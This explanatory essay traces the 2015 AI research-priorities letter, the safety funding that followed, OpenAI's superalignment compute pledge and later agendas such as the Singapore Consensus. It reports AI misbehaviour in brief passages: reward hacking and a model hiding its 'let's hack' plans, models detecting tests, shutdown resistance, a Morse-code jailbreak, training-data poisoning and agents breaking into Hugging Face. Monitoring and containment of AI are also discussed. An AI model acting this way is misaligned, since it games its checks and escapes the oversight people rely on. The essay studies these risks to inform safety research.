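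The early signatories included much of the field's leadership. Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), signed, as did DeepMind's founders, Horvitz at Microsoft, and Norvig, Hinton and Sutskever at Google. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who thought superintelligence might end humanity, also signed, as did LeCun and Etzioni, who spent the next few years arguing against that idea. Musk is 37th and Hawking 46th in the list printed in *AI Magazine*, although *The Independent*'s headline began with them.

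### A milder text than the 2014 article

In the third of the letter's four paragraphs, the signatories recommend "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial". They add that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Most of the letter is background. It defines intelligence, roughly, as the ability to make good decisions, plans and inferences, and describes a loop in which small improvements in AI become worth large sums of money, which attracts more investment in research.

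The University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) noted that all four 2014 authors signed the new letter, which it called "rather modest". Both texts share the premise that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. But the 2014 article went on to describe machines that manipulate leaders and invent incomprehensible weapons, whereas the letter mentions only "potential pitfalls" and doesn't use the words "risk", "danger" or "superintelligence". The letter's hopes are smaller too, as it mentions ending disease and poverty but not war, which the 2014 authors thought AI might also help to end.

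The difference probably reflects the intended readers. Hawking and his co-authors wanted newspaper readers to stop dismissing the subject as science fiction. The letter was for AI researchers, who would have to do the research and might not have welcomed a warning that their field could kill everyone.

### Economics, law and ethics

Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the longer paper that the Future of Life Institute attached to the letter. They described its contents as examples, not a complete list. An early copy is dated 23 January, so they were still revising the paper after the letter came out.

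The paper begins with economics. It calls for forecasts of which jobs AI would automate, in what order, and how this would affect the wages of less skilled workers and creative professionals. It also calls for research on policies such as basic income and retraining. Some groups of people who don't need to work, such as the aristocrats of antiquity and many citizens of Qatar today, have flourished, while unemployed people are often unhappy and isolated. The paper calls for research into which policies and social norms explain the difference.

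Another item is how to measure the economy, since GDP per person might not capture the gains and losses of a heavily automated one. For example, if people get free advice from an AI system instead of paying an accountant, measured output can fall even though the advice is no worse.

The best-known legal example came from the conference programme, with slightly different numbers. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual US traffic deaths, the manufacturers might receive "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". Most of the people saved would never know it, but the families of the 20,000 who still died could sue the manufacturers. At present much of that liability falls on drivers. A company could therefore make roads much safer and still lose money, unless legislators change who pays.

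One ethics question in the paper is how a self-driving car should weigh a small chance of injuring a person against the near-certainty of expensive damage. Suppose the chance is one in a million and the damage would cost $50,000. A car that always accepts the damage treats one injury as at least as bad as losing $50 billion. Hardly anyone values injuries that highly in other decisions, so somebody has to choose a lower figure. Another question is whether national standards should govern that choice. The remaining ethics questions concern privacy, the professional duties of computer scientists, and autonomous weapons, which were the subject of a separate open letter in July 2015.

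### Four technical problems

The rest of the paper is about computer science. It has four headings, and for three of them the authors add a short question that an engineer might ask:

| Heading | What researchers should work out | The engineer's question |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | How to prove that a system has the formal properties its designers want | Did I build the system right? |
| Validity | How to make sure that a system which meets its formal requirements doesn't also do something unwanted | Did I build the right system? |
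| Security | How to stop unauthorised people from manipulating the system | (none given) |
| Control | How people can keep meaningful control once the system is running | I built the system wrong, so can I fix it? |

#### Verification

To verify a system, engineers write an exact specification of what it must do and then prove that it always meets that specification. They had already done this for some ordinary software. For example, the core of an operating system called seL4 has a mathematical proof that gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations.

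A proof about an AI system takes the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". For a self-driving car, φ might be that the brakes can reduce its speed by 8 metres per second every second, and ψ that it never hits a stationary obstacle. At 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), the car needs 30² / (2 × 8) ≈ 56 metres to stop. The engineers would have to prove that the car always starts braking at least that far from the obstacle.

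That's feasible if people wrote the braking rules. If the car learned them from examples, the engineers may have to fall back on statistical guarantees, which state that with probability at least 1 − δ the error rate is no more than ε. In the simplest case, a program searches a fixed set of |H| possible rules for one that fits all its training examples. The guarantee holds if the number of examples is at least

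(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Suppose the rules are all the possible settings of a million 32-bit numbers, a very small neural network by today's standards. The formula then requires about 22 trillion examples for 99% confidence that the error rate is at most one in a million. Real networks often learn well from far fewer examples, but the theorem doesn't guarantee anything in those cases. The examples must also be drawn independently, under the same conditions in which people will use the system, but road conditions change.

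The paper's long-term problem is how to verify a system that rewrites itself. An AI system might be designed to build a successor only if it can prove the successor is trustworthy. If the successor reasons by the same mathematical rules, the system would have to prove that those rules never lead to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic can prove this about itself. The paper said it wasn't yet clear whether anyone could get around the problem.

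#### Validity

A car can pass verification and still be dangerous, for example if φ is false. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 1 metre per second every second, and it would need 450 metres to stop instead of 56. The proof would still be correct, but it wouldn't apply on ice because it assumes φ.

The other possibility is that ψ is the wrong requirement. A car can meet the requirement that it never hit anything by never leaving the garage. The paper borrows an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which designers ask a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible when they should have asked for a clean floor. The robot endlessly empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again.

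No proof can rule out this kind of mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to compare the specification with. I think this is the paper's most important point. It applies beyond robots with written specifications, because a developer who trains a system with rewards also specifies a goal and can get it wrong.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" predicted that, in the long term, very capable systems would manipulate their own reward signals, a more sophisticated version of a cleaning robot tipping out dirt so that it can clean it up again. It also questioned whether anyone could write down human values in full, since even the law would be unsatisfactory if it were applied literally, without people to interpret it. It suggested that systems might learn values instead, for example through inverse reinforcement learning, in which a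 system watches what people do and works out what they want. This is difficult because people make mistakes, and a system that assumes a chess player is perfectly rational will conclude from a loss that the player wanted to lose.

#### Security

The authors expected AI both to suffer cyberattacks and to carry them out. Much of the short-term work they proposed is ordinary computer security, such as removing the bugs that let attackers in. Systems that learn have an additional weakness. *Rise of Concerns about AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) pointed out that an attacker could change such a system's behaviour by manipulating its training data. For example, someone who relabels enough pictures of stop signs could make a self-driving car misread the signs without breaking into the car's computer.

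The long-term part instead concerns how to protect the world from the system. The authors thought that if researchers hadn't solved validity and control, they might need "containers" for AI systems whose behaviour could be harmful outside. In 2015 this was mostly a subject for theorists. The Hugging Face incident of 2026 is the sort of failure that containers are meant to prevent.

#### Control

Self-driving cars and autonomous weapons sometimes have to hand control back to a person. Dietterich and Horvitz noted that misunderstandings when pilots took over from autopilots had contributed to airline accidents. At motorway speed, a car travels 150 metres in the five seconds a driver might need to understand the situation. The research question is how the system can predict that it will need a person, and what it should tell that person.

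The long-term problem is that a system, like Russell's coffee robot, may resist being switched off because resisting helps it achieve its goal. The paper calls systems without this tendency "corrigible" and suggests that researchers might design goals that make systems corrigible.

Designing a robot that lets people switch it off is harder than it sounds. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for finishing its task and none if someone switches it off. It can then score more by disabling the switch. If its designers give it 20 points for being switched off, it scores more by pressing the switch itself. If they give it exactly 10, both outcomes score the same, but the robot gains nothing by keeping the switch working.

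### What the short-term and long-term lists share

All the economic, legal and ethical research is on the short-term list. The four technical headings appear on both the short-term and long-term lists, and the authors expected some of the same methods to be useful for both. Methods that remove bugs from today's software would also remove them from more general systems, and better guarantees for machine learning would help with both kinds of system. A researcher who thought superintelligence was centuries away could therefore do work that was useful to people who expected it sooner.

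The overlap is strongest for validity, where the vacuum cleaner and the superhuman system fail in the same way. It's weaker for verification. The authors hoped that engineers could build AI out of separate modules, prove properties of each and combine the results, but developers now train frontier models as large networks that don't divide up so neatly. Some of the long-term items, such as containers and self-rewriting systems, had little use in 2015 to anyone who didn't take the prospect of very capable AI seriously.

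The authors justified the long-term research by comparing it to home insurance. People insure their houses even though a fire is unlikely, so the chance of building AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks need only be "non-negligible" to justify a modest investment. They also cited technologies that experts had wrongly dismissed as impossible, such as interplanetary travel, which Britain's Astronomer Royal called "utter bilge" in 1956.

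I don't think the insurance comparison quite works. An insurer pays after a fire whether or not the owner understood fires, but AI safety research helps only if it succeeds in developing protections that don't exist yet.

The long-term list also leaves out political questions, such as who should own or govern a superhuman system and what happens if several companies race to build one. Later agendas built on the technical part. For example, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes many of its own directions as approaches to these broader priorities.

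### Did the letter spread alarm or calm it?

News coverage was much more dramatic than the letter. Even AFP, in a fairly restrained report, wrote that the signatories were urging a focus on safety "to prevent dangers to society". BBC News ran a headline about experts pledging to rein in AI research, which the letter doesn't propose. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was alarmed that reporters had concentrated almost entirely on superintelligence. She told Popular Science (*An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*, 2015) that the organisers wanted to show AI researchers as responsible people trying to build beneficial machines.

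In the final version of the paper, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark added that some people had called the research agenda itself "anti-AI", a description they "vigorously contest". They didn't name these critics. The January version doesn't mention the complaint, so it presumably reached them during the year. The critics who spoke publicly mostly blamed journalists, or Musk and Hawking, rather than the letter.

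Several signatories seem to have signed because the text was mild. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who helped with both documents, said the aim was to calm the hysteria and draw attention to nearer problems. He said of superintelligence, "it's not that big of a worry for us", and thought a few people could study it. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Australia, held a similar view. In *Artificial Intelligence should benefit society, not create threats* (2015), he wrote that threatening AI was probably 30 or 40 years away, but admitted that researchers had been giving that answer for 30 or 40 years. He was more concerned about jobs and weapons.

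Etzioni rejected the "popular dystopian vision of AI" because he thought it confused intelligence with autonomy. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quoted the passage. Both founders of the start-up Vicarious also signed. The company told a journalist that it was doing nothing to guard against superintelligence, according to the summary in Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015).

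The letter was still connected to superintelligence. Half of the main conference sessions were about it, as is much of the attached paper. Popular Science had presented the letter as almost bloodless, but added an update when Musk announced a $10 million donation for AI safety research through the institute. The writer admitted underplaying how much the institute wanted to act on superintelligence. The organisers wanted to reassure the public and to get long-term research started, and they wrote a letter that people could sign for either reason.

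Dietterich and Horvitz stated the sceptical signatories' position most carefully. In October 2015 they urged computer scientists to focus on bugs, cyberattacks, machines that follow instructions too literally, handovers between people and machines, and the effects of automation on the economy. They also supported research on the risk of losing control of AI, even if people judged that risk "to be very small and far in the future". But they thought the idea of an intelligence explosion conflicted with what computer scientists knew about the limits of algorithms.

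Selman had made the same serious objection. For some problems, each extra variable doubles the work. A computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more variables, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. If AI research were like that, self-improvement would soon slow down. However, these limits apply to finding exact answers in the hardest cases, and human researchers face them too. They don't show that a machine must stop at or near the human level. Selman also suspected there might be fundamental barriers to computers becoming great programmers, but AI now writes most of Anthropic's code.

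Horvitz now appears to take an intelligence explosion more seriously, since he co-wrote the September 2026 paper about one.

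## Has the research been funded, and what do researchers ask for now?

On 15 January, four days after the 2015 letter came out, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. CSER (2015) announced that most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. Musk explained that leading AI researchers had said safety was important and that he agreed. He had also just attended the Puerto Rico conference with many of them, so it's hard to separate the effect of the letter from that of the conference.

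### The first grants

The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $6 million of Musk's gift on a first round of funding, with separate categories for research projects and new research centres, according to Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute*.

Nearly 300 teams applied, and on 1 July 2015 the institute announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million (Kumar (2015), *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). The largest known award was $1.5 million for a policy centre run by Oxford and Cambridge. That leaves an average of about $150,000 for each of the other 36 teams. Over three years, this comes to $50,000 a year, roughly the cost of one doctoral student.

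The funded projects closely followed the 2015 agenda. Three projects, including teams at Berkeley and Oxford, worked on systems that learn what people want by watching them. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon studied how AI systems could explain their decisions, and Michael Webb at Stanford studied the economic effects. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* mentions $136,000 for a study of how to keep AI weapons under meaningful human control. Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute received a grant to work on superintelligent systems. Dietterich, who doubted there would be an intelligence explosion, also received a grant. He wanted learning systems to notice when they were in a situation their designers hadn't anticipated.

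The institute held back about $4 million for the areas that turned out to be most promising. Jaan Tallinn compared building advanced AI to launching a rocket, where the first challenge is acceleration but somebody soon has to think about steering. By 2023, a group of well-known researchers had concluded that nearly all the money was still going into making AI more powerful.

### Why a third?

The 2015 letter recommended "expanded research" but didn't specify how much. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked large technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on safety and ethical use. The article's 25 authors include Russell, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024.

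Their first reason is that companies were tripling their investment in training the best models every year, while only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

They also argued that models don't automatically become safer as they become more capable. A company can often make a model more capable by training a bigger one with more computing power. But bigger models are harder to interpret, and more capable ones are better at exploiting weaknesses in tests. Some kinds of robustness improve with size, while others stay the same or get worse. So these problems need researchers who work on them directly. If those researchers don't succeed, a careful developer has to choose between releasing an unsafe system and falling behind a less careful developer.

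Bengio and colleagues admitted that nobody knows whether technical work can solve the problems in time. But few people had tried, which is a reason to expect more work to help, and they thought preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early.

These are good reasons to spend much more than 3%, but they don't explain why the right figure is a third rather than a fifth or a half. The authors describe a third as comparable to spending on AI capabilities, which presumably leaves another third for other work, such as turning models into products. If budgets are divided roughly as publications are, the request means an 11- to 33-fold increase, and a field can't train that many good researchers in a year or two.

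It's possible to estimate what a third would cost in speed. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. (The 5% is an assumption. Gan didn't measure it.) Safety then gets 5 of the 55 points that go to research, or 9%. If it got a third of those 55 points, capability research would keep about 37 instead of 50. When progress rises with the square root of computing power, as it does in one version of the model, the new pace is

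√(36.7 / 50) ≈ 0.86

or 14% slower. The company could also take the computing power from its customers. Capability research would then lose nothing, but the customers' share would have to fall from 45% to 25%.

Gan also estimates what extra safety work might achieve. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, moving computing power from serving customers to safety work, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Both results depend on guesses about how dangerous AI is and how quickly safety research produces results, so they illustrate the argument and are not forecasts.

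### How much effort goes into safety now?

AI companies don't normally publish what share of their research budgets they spend on safety, so most estimates count papers.

The most encouraging figures come from the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. In 2019, 9 of the 2,701 papers they accepted (0.3%) were about safety. The share rose to 4.2% in 2024 and, not counting NeurIPS, to 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979 papers). A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, counting work on frontier systems and misalignment as safety and putting fairness, truthfulness and reliability in other categories. The one-third request also covers "ethical use", so 8.3% understates the share of papers that would qualify. But interpretability papers, which study a model's internal workings, count as safety even if they have little to do with any serious danger.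 They are the largest group, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019. Only 9 safety papers are mainly about control.

Other counts differ widely. In April 2024, Semafor reported that safety made up 2% of all AI research, according to Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. The observatory says it had to write its own definition of the field because there is no authoritative journal and no accepted standard for what belongs in it. Its current tables credit US organisations with 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The conference count for the same years is 585. Most of the difference is presumably because the observatory covers all English-language articles and not just three conferences, but its definition is also much broader.

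*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the academic papers it covered dealt with high-stakes risks of AI that people already use. More funding alone wouldn't change this, because outside researchers also need access to company data, and probably legal protection when they use it.

Counting what companies publish can also be misleading. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* classifies the titles of posts and papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but its author warns that the results may have little connection with how much effort each company puts into safety. A company that publishes its safety work and keeps its capability research secret would look more careful than it is.

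The papers' acknowledgements also give some idea of who funds the work. Open Philanthropy appears in 120 of the safety papers at the three conferences, the next most common philanthropic funder in 10, and the Future of Life Institute in 8. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a connection to a specialist safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with full text available did, or 16%. Most of the recent growth therefore comes from researchers outside the small group of organisations that started the field, which is roughly what the organisers of the 2015 letter hoped for.

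Much more philanthropic money may soon be available. In October 2026, Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund if its stockholders agreed. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reported that the company had been valued at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, which would make the stake worth nearly $50 billion. But Anthropic gave AI's effects on jobs as its example of what the fund might address, and said little about who would receive the money.

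None of these measures shows what share of spending goes to the research, and papers are cheap compared with computing power. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the company spends as much as the whole 2015 grant round in about an hour and a half.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

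In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to solve superintelligence alignment within four years. The company pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded, because "secured to date" limited it to 20% of the computing power the company had in July 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing has been growing about threefold a year. If its computing power had grown at the same rate, that 20% would have been less than 1% of the total by July 2026.

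The team apparently didn't get even that. On 21 May 2024, the day after *Science* published the one-third request, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it had never received anything close to 20%. Managers set its budget each quarter and routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. One of them said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of it at the end.

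Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions, but Leike had said much the same in public when he resigned a few days earlier, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever left that week too. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved its members to other work. Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by August, including the co-founder John Schulman.

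That month, Sam Altman restated the promise as at least 20% of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company", as quoted in Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*. OpenAI also denied that it had ever promised the computing power to one team. Its original announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI pledged the 20% to aligning superintelligence, and described the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate, existing work. Altman's wording lets OpenAI count both, which makes the promise much easier to keep.

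According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker in 2026 put the team's actual share at about 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware. When the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing."

A promise like this is hard to enforce unless it specifies what counts as safety, what total the percentage applies to, and who will check. The one-third request doesn't specify these either.

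### What would the researchers work on?

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a successor to the 2015 agenda. It came from a meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025, held to agree on what safety researchers should do next. The more than 100 participants came from 11 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several Chinese institutions. Russell and Tegmark, who had helped write the 2015 list, were on the planning committee. The paper sorts the research into three areas.

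**Risk assessment** means finding out how likely and how severe a harm is. In an "uplift study", for example, researchers ask some people to plan a biological attack with the help of an AI system and others to do it without one. The difference between the groups' results shows how much danger the system adds.

**Development** means building systems that people have good reason to trust. One AI system found flaws in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and passed the tests without solving the problems. When its developer trained it not to make such plans, it learned to hide them. Researchers need ways to specify what they want without leaving such loopholes, and ways to check the result.

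**Control** means monitoring a system after its release and intervening if something goes wrong. For example, a weaker, trusted model could monitor a stronger, untrusted one. The limits of this approach are unclear. The authors cite Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics which says that a controller generally has to be at least as complex as whatever it controls. That suggests a limit on what people can supervise, even with AI's help.

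All four technical headings from 2015 survive in some form:

| 2015 heading | Place in the 2025 document | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Part of development | Red-teaming and the study of models' internal workings join mathematical proof |
| Validity | Part of development, under the name "validation" | "Validity" now means how well a test measures what it claims to measure |
| Security | No heading of its own | Divided among malicious prompts, tampering with models, theft and containment |
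| Control | One of the three main areas | Adds the monitoring of users, chips and AI systems across society |

Researchers still ask the engineers' questions for verification and validity in almost the same words, but they now expect less from verification. In 2015, researchers hoped to prove that AI systems would behave as specified. Song and colleagues say that current methods can't give strong assurances of this kind about frontier models, and they suggest other sorts of evidence as well. For example, researchers can deliberately train a model with a hidden flaw and see whether their safety methods find it.

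The biggest addition is risk assessment. In 2015 a designer could usually list what a program was able to do, but people keep discovering new abilities in today's general-purpose models after release. For example, researchers found that one system would give bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. Another new idea is that rivals could share some safety research without losing much, as Boeing and Airbus do with information about accidents.

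The Singapore document leaves out policy research and drops most of the economics and law in the 2015 agenda, which asked about basic income and about who should pay when a self-driving car kills someone. Jobs and inequality remain as effects to measure, and the law remains as something AI systems should learn to follow. This narrower scope probably made it easier for American and Chinese participants to agree. The Singapore document says that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient, so a government that funded everything on the list would still have to work out the non-technical questions.

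#### The 2026 update

A second meeting, in May 2026, drew participants from 13 countries. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) made societal resilience a fourth area, where in 2025 it had been a short section in the area on control. They moved it up because prevention was failing too often. AI had raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%, and models that anyone can download, often with safeguards that are easy to remove, were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Research on resilience includes faster ways to repair software and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

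Risk assessment has also become harder. Some models now detect when they are being tested and behave differently. When the research group Apollo tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo concluded the tests couldn't provide reliable evidence of alignment. Developers also increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, so someone has to check whether the overseeing systems can be trusted.

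The 2026 authors write that investment in capabilities still outpaces safety work, and they ask companies and governments to speed up their funding, though they don't repeat the request for a third. They also write that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, which weakens the case for treating research money as the main answer. For example, the science of preventing sexual images of children is fairly mature, and the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt it. Research funding helps with problems nobody knows how to solve, such as models that recognise tests, but companies that don't use known solutions need a stronger incentive.

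### Does safety research make AI more capable?

A sceptic could object that money for safety also pays for faster progress. OpenAI's superalignment team, for example, wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a person, and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. A system like that could presumably also research how to make AI more capable, which is how an intelligence explosion is supposed to start. Work on reliability has a similar effect on a smaller scale. Bengio, Kankanhalli and their co-authors describe doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents as a leading obstacle to their use, so solving those problems would help companies sell more agents.

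The objection is that safety research produces capability. The 2023 article's argument that bigger models don't solve safety problems is only a partial reply, because it addresses a different claim, that capability research will produce safety as a by-product.

How much safety research also speeds up AI depends on the topic. Work that makes a chatbot follow instructions more closely is useful to its developer, who would probably pay for it anyway. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't make the model better at ordinary tasks, and neither does monitoring it for interference with its own off-switch. Some of this work could still do harm, because a method for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities could help people who want to misuse them. But a funder worried about speeding up AI can choose topics where the side effects are small, which are also the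 topics companies have least reason to fund themselves.

The overlap between safety and capability research matters more for rules that set a safety share. In Gan's model, a regulator loses little by fixing the share before anyone knows how well safety research works, provided the research doesn't also advance capability. If it does, the rule can cost more or less than the regulator expected, and the best share changes. A company required to spend a third of its budget on safety could also exploit the overlap by relabeling its work on more obedient chatbots as safety research and changing nothing else. Cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but Gan notes that telling safety research from capability research is harder. To check a one-third rule, an inspector would have to look at the research projects themselves.

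## Do warnings about the long term draw attention from present benefits and harms?

People worried about superintelligence and people worried about self-driving cars both signed the 2015 research letter. By 2023, many researchers who studied harms from AI already in use had come to think that talk of extinction drew attention from those harms. Other computer scientists complained that such talk obscured AI's benefits.

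### The benefits and harms that signatories named

| Date | Statement | Benefits | Harms other than losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2014 | Newspaper article on superintelligent machines | An end to war, disease and poverty | Autonomous weapons, economic dislocation |
| January 2015 | Research letter | An end to disease and poverty | None by name, only "potential pitfalls" |
| March 2023 | Pause letter | A "flourishing" future | Propaganda, lost jobs, power in the hands of "unelected tech leaders" |
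| March 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Better health and greater prosperity | Monopolies, manipulation of children, addiction, unlabelled AI content, loss of privacy |
| July 2026 | We Must Act Now | Higher productivity and living standards | Lost jobs, concentrated wealth |

The hopes have become more modest. Nobody in the later texts promises an end to war, and the economists of 2026 hoped for higher living standards. The 2014 and 2015 texts don't list scientific progress as a separate benefit, though ending disease would require a lot of it.

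The harms named in these statements have become more numerous and specific. Hawking and his co-authors listed them in the order they expected them, with weapons first, economic upheaval in the medium term and loss of control last. In the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute asked whether we should let machines fill our information channels with "propaganda and untruth" and automate away even the fulfilling jobs. By 2026 people had used chatbots for years, and the complaints were about products they knew. The petition version of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* mentions surveillance, children hooked on AI, disinformation and higher energy bills.

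Concern about jobs now spans both the near term and the long term. The 2014 piece took its point about dislocation from a book co-written by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. He later helped organise the statement announced in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which sixteen Nobel laureates signed. The signatories want more research on AI's economic effects, and new policies and institutions to deal with them. They fear that AI could put many people out of work, according to Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Job loss is a familiar near-term worry, but here it rests on a forecast that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years.

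The first four texts in the table (the 2014 article, the 2015 letter, the pause letter and the declaration's 33 principles) do not mention biased decisions, although researchers had documented bias in hiring and face-recognition software years before the pause letter. Researchers who study discrimination therefore had some reason to feel overlooked.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" reply

The pause letter cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", which argued that language models string together plausible words without understanding them. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, objected. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

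Their joint reply came out on 31 March 2023 on the website of DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru had founded. They accused the pause letter of ignoring three kinds of harm:

- Companies exploit workers and take other people's data to make products that enrich a few firms.
- Synthetic media spreads, reproducing oppression and polluting the information people rely on.
- Power collects in a few hands, which makes social inequality worse.

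They also named the groups they had in mind, including immigrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work companies had used without permission, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems.

Gebru and her co-authors held the companies responsible. They objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds" because it encourages people to trust chatbots too much and to blame the software for what its makers do. They asked for laws requiring companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say. They saw the race to build bigger models as a series of decisions made for profit, which regulation could change.

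The reply overstates its case when it says the pause letter addresses none of these harms. The letter mentions propaganda and unaccountable technology leaders, and DAIR itself welcomed the letter's proposal to watermark synthetic media.

#### How could a warning do harm?

The strongest argument that long-term warnings draw attention from present harms is that time is limited, even for people who remember those harms. A parliament passes only a few technology laws a year, and a committee that spends the spring on superintelligence can't spend those weeks on hiring software. Funders and journalists have similar limits.

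Warnings can also influence which rules seem adequate. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the pause would not have affected systems already on the market. Even if every company had obeyed, an artist whose work had been used to train an existing image generator would have gained nothing. If politicians had then felt they had dealt with AI, she would have been worse off. Some critics add that this suits the companies, but that is a separate argument about motives.

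In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line and disagrees with the editors. Their argument assumes, without proving it, that the long-term danger is smaller or harder to prevent than whatever people would otherwise work on. Much of the disagreement about attention is therefore about how likely the long-term risk is. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone won't accept that hiring software should come first, while someone who thinks the chance is zero will object to any time spent on extinction.

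In 2023, Gebru and her co-authors called the long-term dangers "imaginary". That claim became harder to defend after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Their argument about responsibility is easier to defend, since OpenAI built those agents and decided to run them.

### Statements in favour of benefits and openness

#### The BCS letter

On 7 June 2023, BCS, the British professional body for computing, invited people to sign a letter against what it called "AI doom". More than 1,370 people had signed by the time the letter came out on 18 July, according to Fortune (2023). They included the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi and Anne-Marie Imafidon, who runs a charity that encourages girls to enter science and technology.

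The three-sentence letter states that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity" and will be a force for good "if we get critical decisions about its development and use right". It adds that Britain could help by setting professional and technical standards, with a code of conduct and properly funded regulators. BCS's chief executive, Rashik Parmar, wanted licensed professionals to create and manage AI, and expected it to become a "trusted co-pilot" in learning, work and healthcare.

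The BCS letter gives no reason for thinking that AI can't threaten human existence. Its "if" also narrows its disagreement with people who warn about extinction, because most of them think the outcome depends on critical decisions too. The letter mentions no present harms, so it would have done little to satisfy Gebru. As a professional body, BCS has an interest in licensing, though that doesn't make licensing a bad idea.

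#### Two letters about openness

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* appeared on 31 October 2023, the day before the British government's AI safety summit, and now has 1,821 signatures. Mozilla, best known for the Firefox browser, brought together people who rarely sign the same statements. They include Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who are both sceptical of long-term risk, Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, who are known for exposing bias in face recognition, and the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa.

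The signatories wanted to reduce "current and future harms", and thought that keeping powerful models under tight company control was the wrong way to do it. They argued that if outsiders can examine a model, independent researchers can find its faults, regulators can check what companies tell them, and new firms can compete. They accepted that people can misuse open models but said the same was true of closed ones.

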